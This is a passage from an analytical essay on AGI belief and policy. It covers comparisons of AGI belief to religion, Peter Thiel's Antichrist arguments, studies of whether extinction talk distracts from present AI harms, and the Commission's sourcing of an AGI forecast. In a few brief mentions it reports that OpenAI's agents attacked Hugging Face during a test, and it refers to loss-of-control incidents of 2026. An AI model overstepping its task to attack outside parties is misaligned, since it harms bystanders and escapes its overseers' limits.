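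Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, describes how these ideas reached government. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003. In 2007 a report by its Joint Economic Committee cited him and discussed the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence. Geraci says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. That may overstate the influence of prophecy, since Congress probably also had ordinary industrial reasons. Geraci sets aside whether the predictions are accurate. He wants people to debate the religious claims openly, because those claims give them particular reasons to fund research.

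Jon Lindsay, who studies international security at Georgia Tech, is more hostile in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025). He sees eschatology, or doctrine about the end of the world, in talk of a godlike machine that saves the faithful and destroys everyone else. He thinks people who fear the machine are looking for a "regulatory katechon", from a biblical word for whatever holds back the end times. His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, and would prefer officials to worry about ordinary problems, such as armies that expect too much of AI.

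Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares going to an AGI conference as a sceptic to "attending a church service for someone else's faith". He doesn't think it is a grift, and describes the people there as well-meaning experts. But he worries that people who hear their prediction that AI is six to ten years from superhuman ability may trust today's fragile systems with work those systems can't do. That could happen even if AGI did arrive within that time.

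In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, the MIT Technology Review journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) compares the reasoning behind belief in AGI to that behind conspiracy theories. He lists three ingredients of a conspiracy theory: a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation from the horrors of this world. He thinks AGI has just about all of them, though he concedes that it is "not exactly" a conspiracy. The most familiar ingredient, a secret group pulling the strings, is missing. At the end, Heaven suggests that the executives who promote AGI fill that role. But that is a claim about who profits from the idea, and it could be true even if the believers' reasoning were sound.

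In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the moral outlook behind much of the push for AGI goes back to Anglo-American eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres say that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the field, and that people there use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols suited to those tasks, instead of a machine meant to know everything.

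### Six signs to look for

A comparison this loose is hard to judge as a whole. It gets easier if each alleged resemblance comes with behaviour that would confirm it:

- A coming end or salvation: believers expect one event to ruin or redeem the world, whatever anyone does.
- Slipping dates: when a prediction fails, they choose a new date and stay as confident as before.
- Overriding stakes: they refuse to weigh the cause against any cost.
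- Special insight: they rely on knowledge that outsiders can't check, and blame doubt on a failing in the doubter.
- Personal sacrifice: they give up money, standing or relationships for the belief.
- Resistance to counter-evidence: they explain away every failure and can't say what would change their minds.

Moravec and Kurzweil promise salvation and think progress makes it inevitable. The comparison with religion fits people who warn of extinction less well. In ancient apocalyptic writing, the end was good news for the faithful because, as Geraci put it in Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*, "God is promising a new world." Yudkowsky expects no new world after the catastrophe he predicts, and he campaigns for governments to prevent it, which would make no sense if he thought it was inevitable. In one of the two endings of the AI Futures Project's scenario, people slow down and things go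 well. But optimists and pessimists often both expect a single turning point, when AI begins to improve itself and everything changes at once.

Believers in AGI do move their dates. Heaven notes that when GPT-5 disappointed enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, they pushed back the date but still expected AGI to arrive. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, reports that a co-creator of that scenario has publicly postponed it too. But anyone who learns that progress is slower than expected ought to move the date, so the charge depends on whether believers also become less confident.

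Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that current methods can never produce AGI. If they can, she thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027. If 2027 ends without AGI, she should choose a later date and also raise the 20% to about 38%. If she moves the date and still says 20%, she has ignored part of the evidence. When forecasters publish only a date, nobody can check whether they have also updated their doubts about current methods.

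Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, told Heaven about a much clearer case. He had spent time with a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the others concluded that the dead must have done something wrong, so no death could count against the belief. A forecaster who announces a revision before the deadline is doing something very different, and expert forecasts of AGI have moved earlier as well as later.

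The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". Some believers do argue as though almost any sacrifice were acceptable. According to Heaven, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want an international ban that governments would enforce even to the point of nuclear retaliation, because they think data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons. This is alarming, but it still compares two disasters, and a critic can dispute the numbers. Others who take extinction seriously accept ordinary trade-offs. In Jones's economic model, the recommended spending was zero in a third of simulations, and someone who believed that nothing could outweigh AGI would have no reason to use such a model.

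The charge that believers claim special insight has better support. Salvaggio says that true believers treat his doubts as a limit of his imagination, ignorance of the latest developments, or a lack of empathy. He adds that people in policy meetings apologise before raising a sceptical point. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called his 165-page manifesto of 2024 *Situational Awareness*, a title that implies that anyone who disagrees lacks it. Heaven writes that believers talk as if they know something he doesn't, but that nobody has been able to tell him what it is.

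These are mostly the impressions of two sceptics, and people inside AI companies do see models before the public does. Outsiders can check what insiders say about a model once the company releases it or lets the UK AI Security Institute test it. But they can't check a feeling of the kind that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly encouraged by leading chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings.

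The evidence of personal sacrifice is thin and mostly old. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI and later co-founded DeepMind, recalled that talking about it in the early 2000s put a researcher on the "lunatic fringe". By 2025 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had put the term in the title of a book, was complaining that AGI research was the sort of career your grandmother would recommend. In any case, sacrifice shows that people are sincere but not that they are right, since martyrs have died for incompatible religions.

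Both sides can be faulted for how they treat counter-evidence. Goertzel told Heaven that he saw no sparks of AGI in language models, but added that "you can't prove it's not true". If that were the whole case for AGI, Heaven would be right to compare the belief to religion. Lindsay makes a related complaint about a book by Henry Kissinger and several co-authors, who predict that AI will bring both order and chaos. A prediction that covers every outcome can't be proved wrong. But one passage he quotes presents loss of control and domination by a single winner as alternatives, and naming two possible disasters is not a contradiction.

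David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who expects AGI in about five years, told Heaven that the accusation was "completely backwards". He thinks the sceptics are the ones relying on faith and denying the obvious, though he conceded that nobody knows for sure. Lindsay bases his near-zero estimate on the nature of intelligence and on the idea that computers "don't give a damn", and names no test result that would change his mind. AI has since done several things that experts thought unlikely, and a sceptic who responds to each one with a new requirement is reasoning much like the believers Heaven describes.

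### Promises of abundance, and the Antichrist

The religious comparison fits promises of abundance better than it fits warnings of doom. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has said that AGI could bring "maximum human flourishing" and let people colonise the galaxy. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, has written that "the takeoff has started" and that intelligence and energy will become wildly abundant in the 2030s. The philosopher Shannon Vallor told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that in such accounts AGI becomes a kind of god that offers relief from earthly suffering.

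The promises can also make everything else look unimportant. Lindsay observes that if AGI would solve every other scientific problem, then building it is the only scientific problem that matters. While promoting a deal with Nvidia for new computing capacity, Altman said on television that without such construction people would have to choose between a cure for cancer and free education. A government that accepted this reasoning could never justify spending the money on hospitals instead. Some of the promises can be checked, however. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict how proteins fold, and biologists can test the next claim of that sort. The promise of an era of flourishing can't be tested because it has no date and no stated conditions.

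The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, uses religious language literally to argue against regulation. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025 and repeated them in Rome the following March. According to Reason (2025), he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Yet Thiel was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, as Heaven notes.

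Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory*, describes the essay that Thiel and Sam Wolfe published in July 2026. Their Antichrist is a kindly administrator who promises peace and safety, and uses the dangers of AI, climate change and nuclear war to justify authority over the whole world. Thiel writes that the subject attracts him mainly because other people ignore it, and that Christians in most earlier centuries would have taken such neglect as a warning that the Antichrist was near. This reasoning treats a lack of discussion as evidence, and the subject is in fact widely discussed. RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* quotes David Gibson of Fordham University, who thinks the end times may be the central impulse of American Christianity.

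Thiel's theory is more plainly resistant to counter-evidence than most of what the AI pessimists have written. His Antichrist looks like a benefactor, so a regulator can't clear herself of suspicion by being decent, competent or right. Lichtenberg concludes that the theory closes the debate, because nobody can discuss how to design a rule with people who think its writers serve ultimate evil. He also points out that these rule-writers would regulate Thiel's investments, but he doesn't accuse Thiel of insincerity.

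Thiel also has arguments that don't depend on the Antichrist. The forum essay *EA as Antichrist* reconstructs one, and an economist can examine each of its steps. According to this argument, people worry about nuclear war, pandemics and AI but too little about a single world government. AI seems to be the only technology that can produce much growth soon, and without growth people will fight over limited resources, so they should accept more risk from AI.

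Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, reports another. Pope Leo XIV had said in a May 2026 encyclical that AI "must be disarmed" and called for more international regulation. Thiel argued that Americans might listen and the Chinese would not, so the pope was slowing only one side in the race. He added that this amounted to working for the Chinese Communists. The insult adds nothing to his point about one-sided restraint, but that point is serious, and Chevalier made it without mentioning the pope.

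Later that year Thiel said the pope had taken up AI to distract people from the church's sexual abuse scandals, according to Letters from Leo's *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI*. The newsletter, which strongly supports the pope, replies that Leo named AI as a priority two days after his election. Even if Thiel were right about the motive, that would not refute the encyclical's arguments.

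### What the resemblance can show

Ruby Thelot, in Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that because warnings about AI resemble ancient prophecies, they matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of old anxieties, a conclusion that Geraci avoided.

This doesn't follow, because stories can give people ideas that later turn out to be correct. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914, and the physicist Leo Szilard had read it before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Anyone who dismissed Szilard's idea because it resembled fiction would have been wrong about the physics.

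The argument from origins also applies to the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* replies that Gebru and Torres's own complaints about millenarianism, the expectation of a coming perfect age, echo theological and ideological writing from the early and middle twentieth century. If religious origins made an idea unfit for policy, their criticism would be unfit too. The history of eugenics is a good reason to check AI systems for discrimination, but it can't show whether a future model would escape its developers' control. Gebru and Torres's recommendation to build systems for defined tasks doesn't depend on that history either; it is attractive because engineers can test such systems.

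The origin of a belief matters if people would hold it whether or not it was true. Geraci's comparison with Japan suggests that culture affects what people expect from machines. He argues that Shinto and Buddhist ideas made it easier for the Japanese to see robots as partners. Factories sometimes held Shinto rituals when they installed their first robots. If Western engineers expect an apocalypse partly because they grew up with the idea, their expectation is weaker evidence that one is coming.

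Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that some danger is real. She consults an expert who would warn her 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. If he warns her, she should raise her estimate to about 32%. Another expert is so committed to the idea that he would warn her 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. His warning alone should raise her estimate from 5% to only about 5.6%.

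So a warning from a believer whose mind is closed is almost no evidence, but it is also no reason to go below 5%. Legislators need evidence that doesn't depend on the believer's judgment. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a better basis for policy than anyone's conviction, because other people can examine the agents' messages and dispute what they mean.

Believers also answer complaints about their tone by saying that people who think everyone may die will naturally sound alarmed. The Thiokol engineers were alarmed about *Challenger*, and they were right. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys at AI Impacts, finds levity more unsettling than alarm. She told Heaven that technology executives say AI is going to kill us, "but they're laughing while they say it".

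This reply answers anyone who treats alarm as a sign of error. But people who sincerely believe in an imaginary danger sound just as alarmed, so the alarm isn't evidence for the danger either. The intensity of the debate harms policymaking by discouraging doubters. If they have to apologise before they speak, as Salvaggio says they do, fewer of them will speak, and a legislator may mistake their silence for agreement.

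### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

A more serious political objection applies even if the believers are rational. Legislators in a liberal democracy aren't supposed to turn religious doctrine into law, even doctrine that intelligent people sincerely hold, because nobody could justify the resulting rules to citizens who don't share it. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same principle to AI when they object to restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

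Read strictly, this means a restriction is legitimate only if no reasonable person rejects the belief behind it. The philosopher John Rawls came close to that view in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he said that citizens deciding the most basic political questions should rely on scientific conclusions only when they aren't controversial.

That would rule out too much ordinary regulation. Reasonable people disagreed in March 2020 about how bad the coronavirus would be, and governments had to act anyway. Regulators require nuclear power stations to prepare for accidents that have never happened. They also require drug companies to test new medicines before selling them, and don't first have to prove that the medicines are harmful.

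Leaving companies alone also relies on the controversial belief that the risk is low enough for other people to bear. A libertarian could answer that restrictions need a justification and freedom doesn't. This is persuasive when people endanger only themselves, but Hugging Face had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it.

On a looser reading, the state only has to offer reasons and evidence that everyone can examine, even if some people remain unconvinced. A law then couldn't rest on Thiel's beliefs about the Antichrist, the theology in the pope's encyclical, or a forecaster's hunch, though Thiel and the pope could still argue for their policies on other grounds. But this standard may let in too much. Anyone can examine the philosophical argument that capable machines would seek power, or a numerologist's calculation of the Second Coming, but that doesn't make either one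 a good enough reason to restrict people.

The other contested risks suggest a standard between these two. People who disagree about a new drug can usually agree on what sort of trial would settle the matter. Astronomers knew how to find out whether the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth. Engineers can test a reactor's pumps and valves, then calculate how often several would fail together. In each case the government can tell the people it restricts how they could show it is wrong.

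Tests exist for only some of the dangers of AI. Researchers can test whether a model helps people break into computers or goes beyond its instructions. A government can therefore require those tests, and restrict a model that fails them, even if many citizens think AGI is a fantasy. It would struggle to justify Yudkowsky's proposed indefinite worldwide moratorium to the same citizens, because there is no agreed test for whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

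Yudkowsky could answer that this standard fails in the case that matters most, because by the time everyone accepted the evidence it would be too late to act. He has a point, since waiting for shared tests works well only for dangers that come with some warning. A temporary limit that ends once researchers have a reliable test would be easier to defend than an indefinite one, because doubters would have to accept only that nobody can yet tell whether the next system is safe.

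But people could say the same about any danger that nobody can test for, including the world government that Thiel warns about. A government that wants even a temporary limit therefore needs some public evidence that the danger is more than merely imaginable. The incidents of 2026 provide a little evidence for loss of control and much less for extinction.

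## Whether attention to AGI crowds out present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to present harms. If it is true, even sincere warnings about AGI can do damage. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important than existing ones diverts "valuable resources and legislative attention". The *Nature* editorial had made much the same complaint that June.

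People and institutions can attend to only so much at once, and they take cues from one another about what matters. This is the usual reason for thinking that attention to AGI crowds out attention to present harms, but it doesn't show which topics lose attention. An hour that a minister spends on superintelligence might otherwise have gone to algorithmic bias or to an unrelated subject such as fisheries. It might even make the minister more interested in AI of every kind.

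The evidence needed depends on whose attention is meant. Researchers can test with an experiment whether the public worries less about bias or fraud after hearing about extinction. To find out whether newspapers, researchers and funders neglect present harms, someone has to count articles and grants over several years. A critic who claims that legislators spend time and money on AGI instead of present harms has to show what they would otherwise have done.

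Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into separate claims. They ask whether each alleged effect occurs, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would reduce attention to those harms. Critics say, for example, that the talk draws investment into AI. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and more investment needn't mean less work on bias. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Their questions are the right ones, although the paper isn't entirely disinterested, because Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

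People who call AGI a "distraction" are also assuming an answer about priorities. If the risk of extinction is negligible, any time devoted to it is wasted, but if the risk is 5%, moving some time from deepfakes to extinction may be sensible. Evidence can show whether attention moved, but people who disagree about the size of the risk will still disagree about whether it should have.

### What headlines about extinction do to public concern

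The best test of the claim about public opinion is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose a convenient one after seeing the results.

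Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group, the control, read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in writing style.

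In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how capable AI was of causing various harms and benefits. They later suspected that respondents were mixing up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood over the next ten years and, separately, about impact. In the third, they asked 4,800 Americans about capability, likelihood and impact. The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines.

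| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
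| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *P* value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If all the headlines had done nothing, we would still expect three or four of the 69 tests to give *P* values below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The adjusted values allow for this.

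The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they didn't consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the first study, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing those harms, though the evidence for this was weaker in the third study.

One result fits the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted *P* value of 0.051 just misses the 0.05 cut-off, but the evidence is about as strong as it would be at 0.049. The effect disappeared in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. However, the third study had no British participants, so it couldn't have reproduced an effect confined to Britain. The people in the second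 study who had read about extinction also rated immediate harms as more likely, if anything, so they may not have been any less worried about them.

People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the two kinds about equally for impact. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Hoes said there that discussing long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of alertness to present problems, a more careful claim than the title of their paper.

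The caution is justified, because reading five headlines once is very different from hearing about superintelligence for three years. A chatbot rewrote the headlines, so they may not have had the force of a front-page story. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants from Prolific, a website where people take surveys, and although they balanced the samples for ideology and gender, these participants may respond to news differently from other people. The participants were also members of the public, who can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. Officials have limited time, so a committee chair who adds one hearing may have to cancel another.

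People's priorities can also shift while their concern about both kinds of harm rises. In the first study, the rating for existential harm rose by 0.28 and the rating for immediate harm by 0.18, so the gap between them narrowed slightly. Anyone who divided a fixed budget according to how worried people are would then give present harms a smaller share.

Opinion polls have a similar limitation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two surveys that used the wording of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Respondents did not have to choose between extinction and fraud, so the 70% could include many people who would put fraud first. To test the distraction hypothesis, pollsters would have to ask the same people to rank the risks,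 and repeat the question as news coverage changes.

### Where the press and the experts look

The news media have given present harms far more space than extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used the language model GPT-4o to extract the harms they described. They found 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm:

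| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could report several kinds of harm. Discrimination appeared in 13.0% of articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Right-leaning outlets reported existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%.

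The coverage figures could also lend some support to the claim that attention to AGI crowds out present harms. Existential risk got almost as much coverage as unsafe content, which includes child abuse material, and about four times as much as environmental damage, though both of those harms are already happening. But the figures don't show that one topic displaced another, because Allaham and colleagues report totals for the whole period. Without stories about extinction, editors might have run more about energy use, or more about topics other than harm, such as share prices.

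The percentages are also rough. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. GPT-4o also put about 15% of 1,060 summaries in a plainly wrong category when they checked it against sorting done by hand. Errors this large matter for small categories, but they are unlikely to eliminate a gap between 50.6% and 7.2%.

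Other studies of the press mostly agree. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found more dramatic coverage in another set of three newspapers, which commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. These findings are compatible, since an article can compare AI with nuclear weapons and still be mostly about job losses.

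North American news stories about AI are often cautionary, but the region's news is often negative about other subjects too. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to infer the moral of news stories from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American stories about AI leaned towards morals about risk, exploitation, greed and bias. They were 15.1 percentage points more likely than stories elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for how negative the articles were in general. They estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of those on other subjects. Because they combined present and future dangers in one "caution" category, they can't tell which worried reporters more.

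Enthusiasm about AI may take more news space away from present harms than warnings of catastrophe do. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors, which found that most research reported largely positive coverage with an economic slant. Filling the technology pages with product launches leaves less room for stories about wrongful arrests, even if none of the coverage mentions superintelligence.

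Most of these measurements stop in 2024, before the incidents of 2026 gave newspapers a new reason to write about loss of control. The OECD's more recent *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports of harm into 14 themes, including privacy, child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some have gained a share of coverage while others have lost it. But a theme's share can fall even when the number of stories about it rises. If newspapers ran 100 stories about privacy out of 500 about AI harms one year, and 150 out of 1,500 the next, privacy's share would fall from 20% to 10% while the number of stories about it rose by half.

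The most cited evidence on research and advocacy is older still. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a December 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction. Grunewald examined how attention to critics focused on present harms had changed since the pause letter. Google searches for most of the leading critics and their organisations held steady or rose, and the critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a simple statistical model, a rise in searches about existential risk was associated with fewer searches about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League, but most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald admitted that the model almost certainly left out other causes.

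Foundations also continued to fund work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so a slower decline wouldn't have been visible by then. A few large grants also don't show how research money was divided between the two fields in 2025 or 2026.

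European policy experts don't seem to have lost interest in present harms. Ojanen and colleagues began their survey in the spring of 2024, about a year after the extinction statement. In the first round, 22 experts each chose up to three AI risks they considered most prominent for democratic societies. Twelve chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation and nine chose discrimination. Five chose the safety and security of advanced AI, and five chose privacy.

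The question was about democracy, so its wording probably favoured disinformation over extinction. When the experts ranked five aims of AI governance, they put guaranteeing the safety of advanced models joint second, just behind transparency and fairness. They seem to have thought both mattered, though several wrote that they were more concerned about near-term and medium-term risks to society than about extinction. The panel was small, and most of the 203 experts Ojanen and colleagues invited never took part. Those who did may have had firm views, which would make them harder to distract.

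### What legislators did, and the reasons they gave

Distraction would do the most damage among legislators, and critics' best example is probably the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with misinformation, bias and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues find this natural, because climate summits also concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss and air pollution to others. That is a reasonable way to plan one meeting, but it protects the victims of bias only if somebody else works on the problems the summit left out.

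In the United States, policymakers did at least some work on present harms. Two days before the summit opened, President Biden issued the executive order that set a computing threshold for the most powerful models, and it also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Buolamwini, who had warned about lost legislative attention that same month, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties had introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference in the previous months. Introducing a bill takes little effort, though, and the order was easier for a later president to revoke than a law would have been.

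California in 2024 is a clearer counterexample, since any displacement there favoured present harms. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation, and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might prove just as disruptive.

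In 2026 California's legislature passed rules on AI in the workplace in the same month as bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, so it clearly had time for both. The frontier bills could still have crowded out a third bill, perhaps on housing discrimination, that failed for lack of committee time. To show that, a critic would need to find such a bill and some record of why it failed.

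The European Union's decisions in the summer of 2026 look more like displacement. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which cover uses such as hiring and policing, where AI already harms people. At about the same time, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules that matter most to people who worry about AGI, those on general-purpose models. The timing alone might suggest that Europe had put future dangers ahead of present ones.

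The reasons for delaying the high-risk duties suggest that attention to AGI didn't cause the delay. Ojanen and colleagues describe the Commission's proposal as a response to growing geopolitical competition, and as part of a wider turn towards competitiveness, deregulation and simpler rules. Concern about extinction isn't among these motives. The high-risk duties also affect far more organisations than the rules for general-purpose models, which apply to a small number of developers, so a government that wants to relieve businesses has an obvious reason to start with the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review, the law that postponed these duties also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, which suggests that legislators hadn't lost interest in present harms.

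The prospect of AGI could still have contributed in another way. Ojanen and colleagues note that talk of an AI race draws on the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a decisive advantage, and that leading AI companies often use such talk to argue against regulation. A government might then weaken protections against bias because it fears falling behind, without considering extinction at all. The AGI debate would have done real harm in that case, but it would be wrong to blame the people who warn about extinction.

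In the autumn of 2026 Truthout, a left-wing American news site, complained that panic over superintelligence had produced little legislation, and that the real threat was the spread of ordinary systems sold as intelligent. Both points may be right, but the article's evidence counts against distraction as the cause of the inaction. Truthout blames lawmakers' fear of hampering innovation and losing ground to China. It also quotes Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who said, "I don't want to regulate anything, I'm a free market conservative." Roy would presumably have voted against a bill on algorithmic bias even if superintelligence had never come up.

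### How one concern can help another

Narayanan once accepted the distraction hypothesis. When Hoes and Gilardi's study came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which the study tested, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby governments. He didn't think the fear had come true for the coalitions either. Since Biden's order, he said, the people worried about safety and the people worried about ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

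Alarm about AGI need not crowd out present harms, because it can increase the total attention that AI receives. Suppose a committee has 100 hours for AI and divides them in proportion to its members' worries, scored at 8 for present harms and 4 for extinction. Present harms get about 67 hours. Then a witness frightens the members, and the scores rise to 8.2 and 5. Present harms now get only about 62 hours, even though the members worry about them more than before. But if the witness also persuades the committee to spend more than about 107 hours on AI, present harms get more time than they did originally.

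Both sides tend to skip this step. Critics assume that the committee will always have 100 hours, and their opponents point to rising concern about everything as though hours were unlimited. After ChatGPT's release, the time that governments spent on AI almost certainly grew by far more than 7%. It is hard to say how much of that growth came from warnings about extinction and how much from people using chatbots. As AI becomes a permanent item on legislative calendars, the total may grow less easily, which would make the critics' assumption more realistic.

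A law can also serve both concerns, as a duty to report incidents does. Someone who mainly fears extinction and someone who mainly fears discrimination can support the same reporting bill for different reasons, which gives it more votes than either concern would bring alone. One expert in Ojanen and colleagues' survey thought talk of safety was partly reductive but could still make international cooperation possible.

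Measures against present harms and measures against AGI risk do sometimes compete. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from a model's training data, which may help prevent discrimination but, some accounts of existential risk imply, would do nothing about a system that pursues its own goals. An agency that can afford ten specialists also has to divide them between testing new models for hacking ability and investigating hiring software. Critics who suspect that AGI distracts from present harms would learn more from such staffing decisions than from headlines, because when an agency moves an investigator from one job to the other, there is a record of the work it gave up.

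## How company claims about AGI reach governments

Most politicians can't judge AI research themselves, so they rely on others for their view of AGI, often the companies trying to build it. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in a speech that AI was expected to approach human reasoning "already next year". The Commission proposes EU laws and budgets, so campaigners asked where she had got this forecast. They were given the names of three heads of technology companies and one academic.

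### From source to speech

Von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, discussed the EU's next seven-year budget. She complained that 90% of the current budget was committed from the start, which left too little for surprises. Her first example of a surprise was AI. When the EU negotiated that budget, she said, "we" thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. Her next examples were storms, floods and heatwaves, which nobody can predict either.

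The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, requested the documents behind the forecast. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the European Commission replied after about three months that it had drawn on its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature, and four people: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio.

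On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). More than 200 had signed within a week. The letter calls the executives' predictions marketing, driven by profit and ideology "rather than empirical evidence and formal proof" (reproduced at length in peberanek, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). It names the three executives as von der Leyen's sources but leaves out Bengio.

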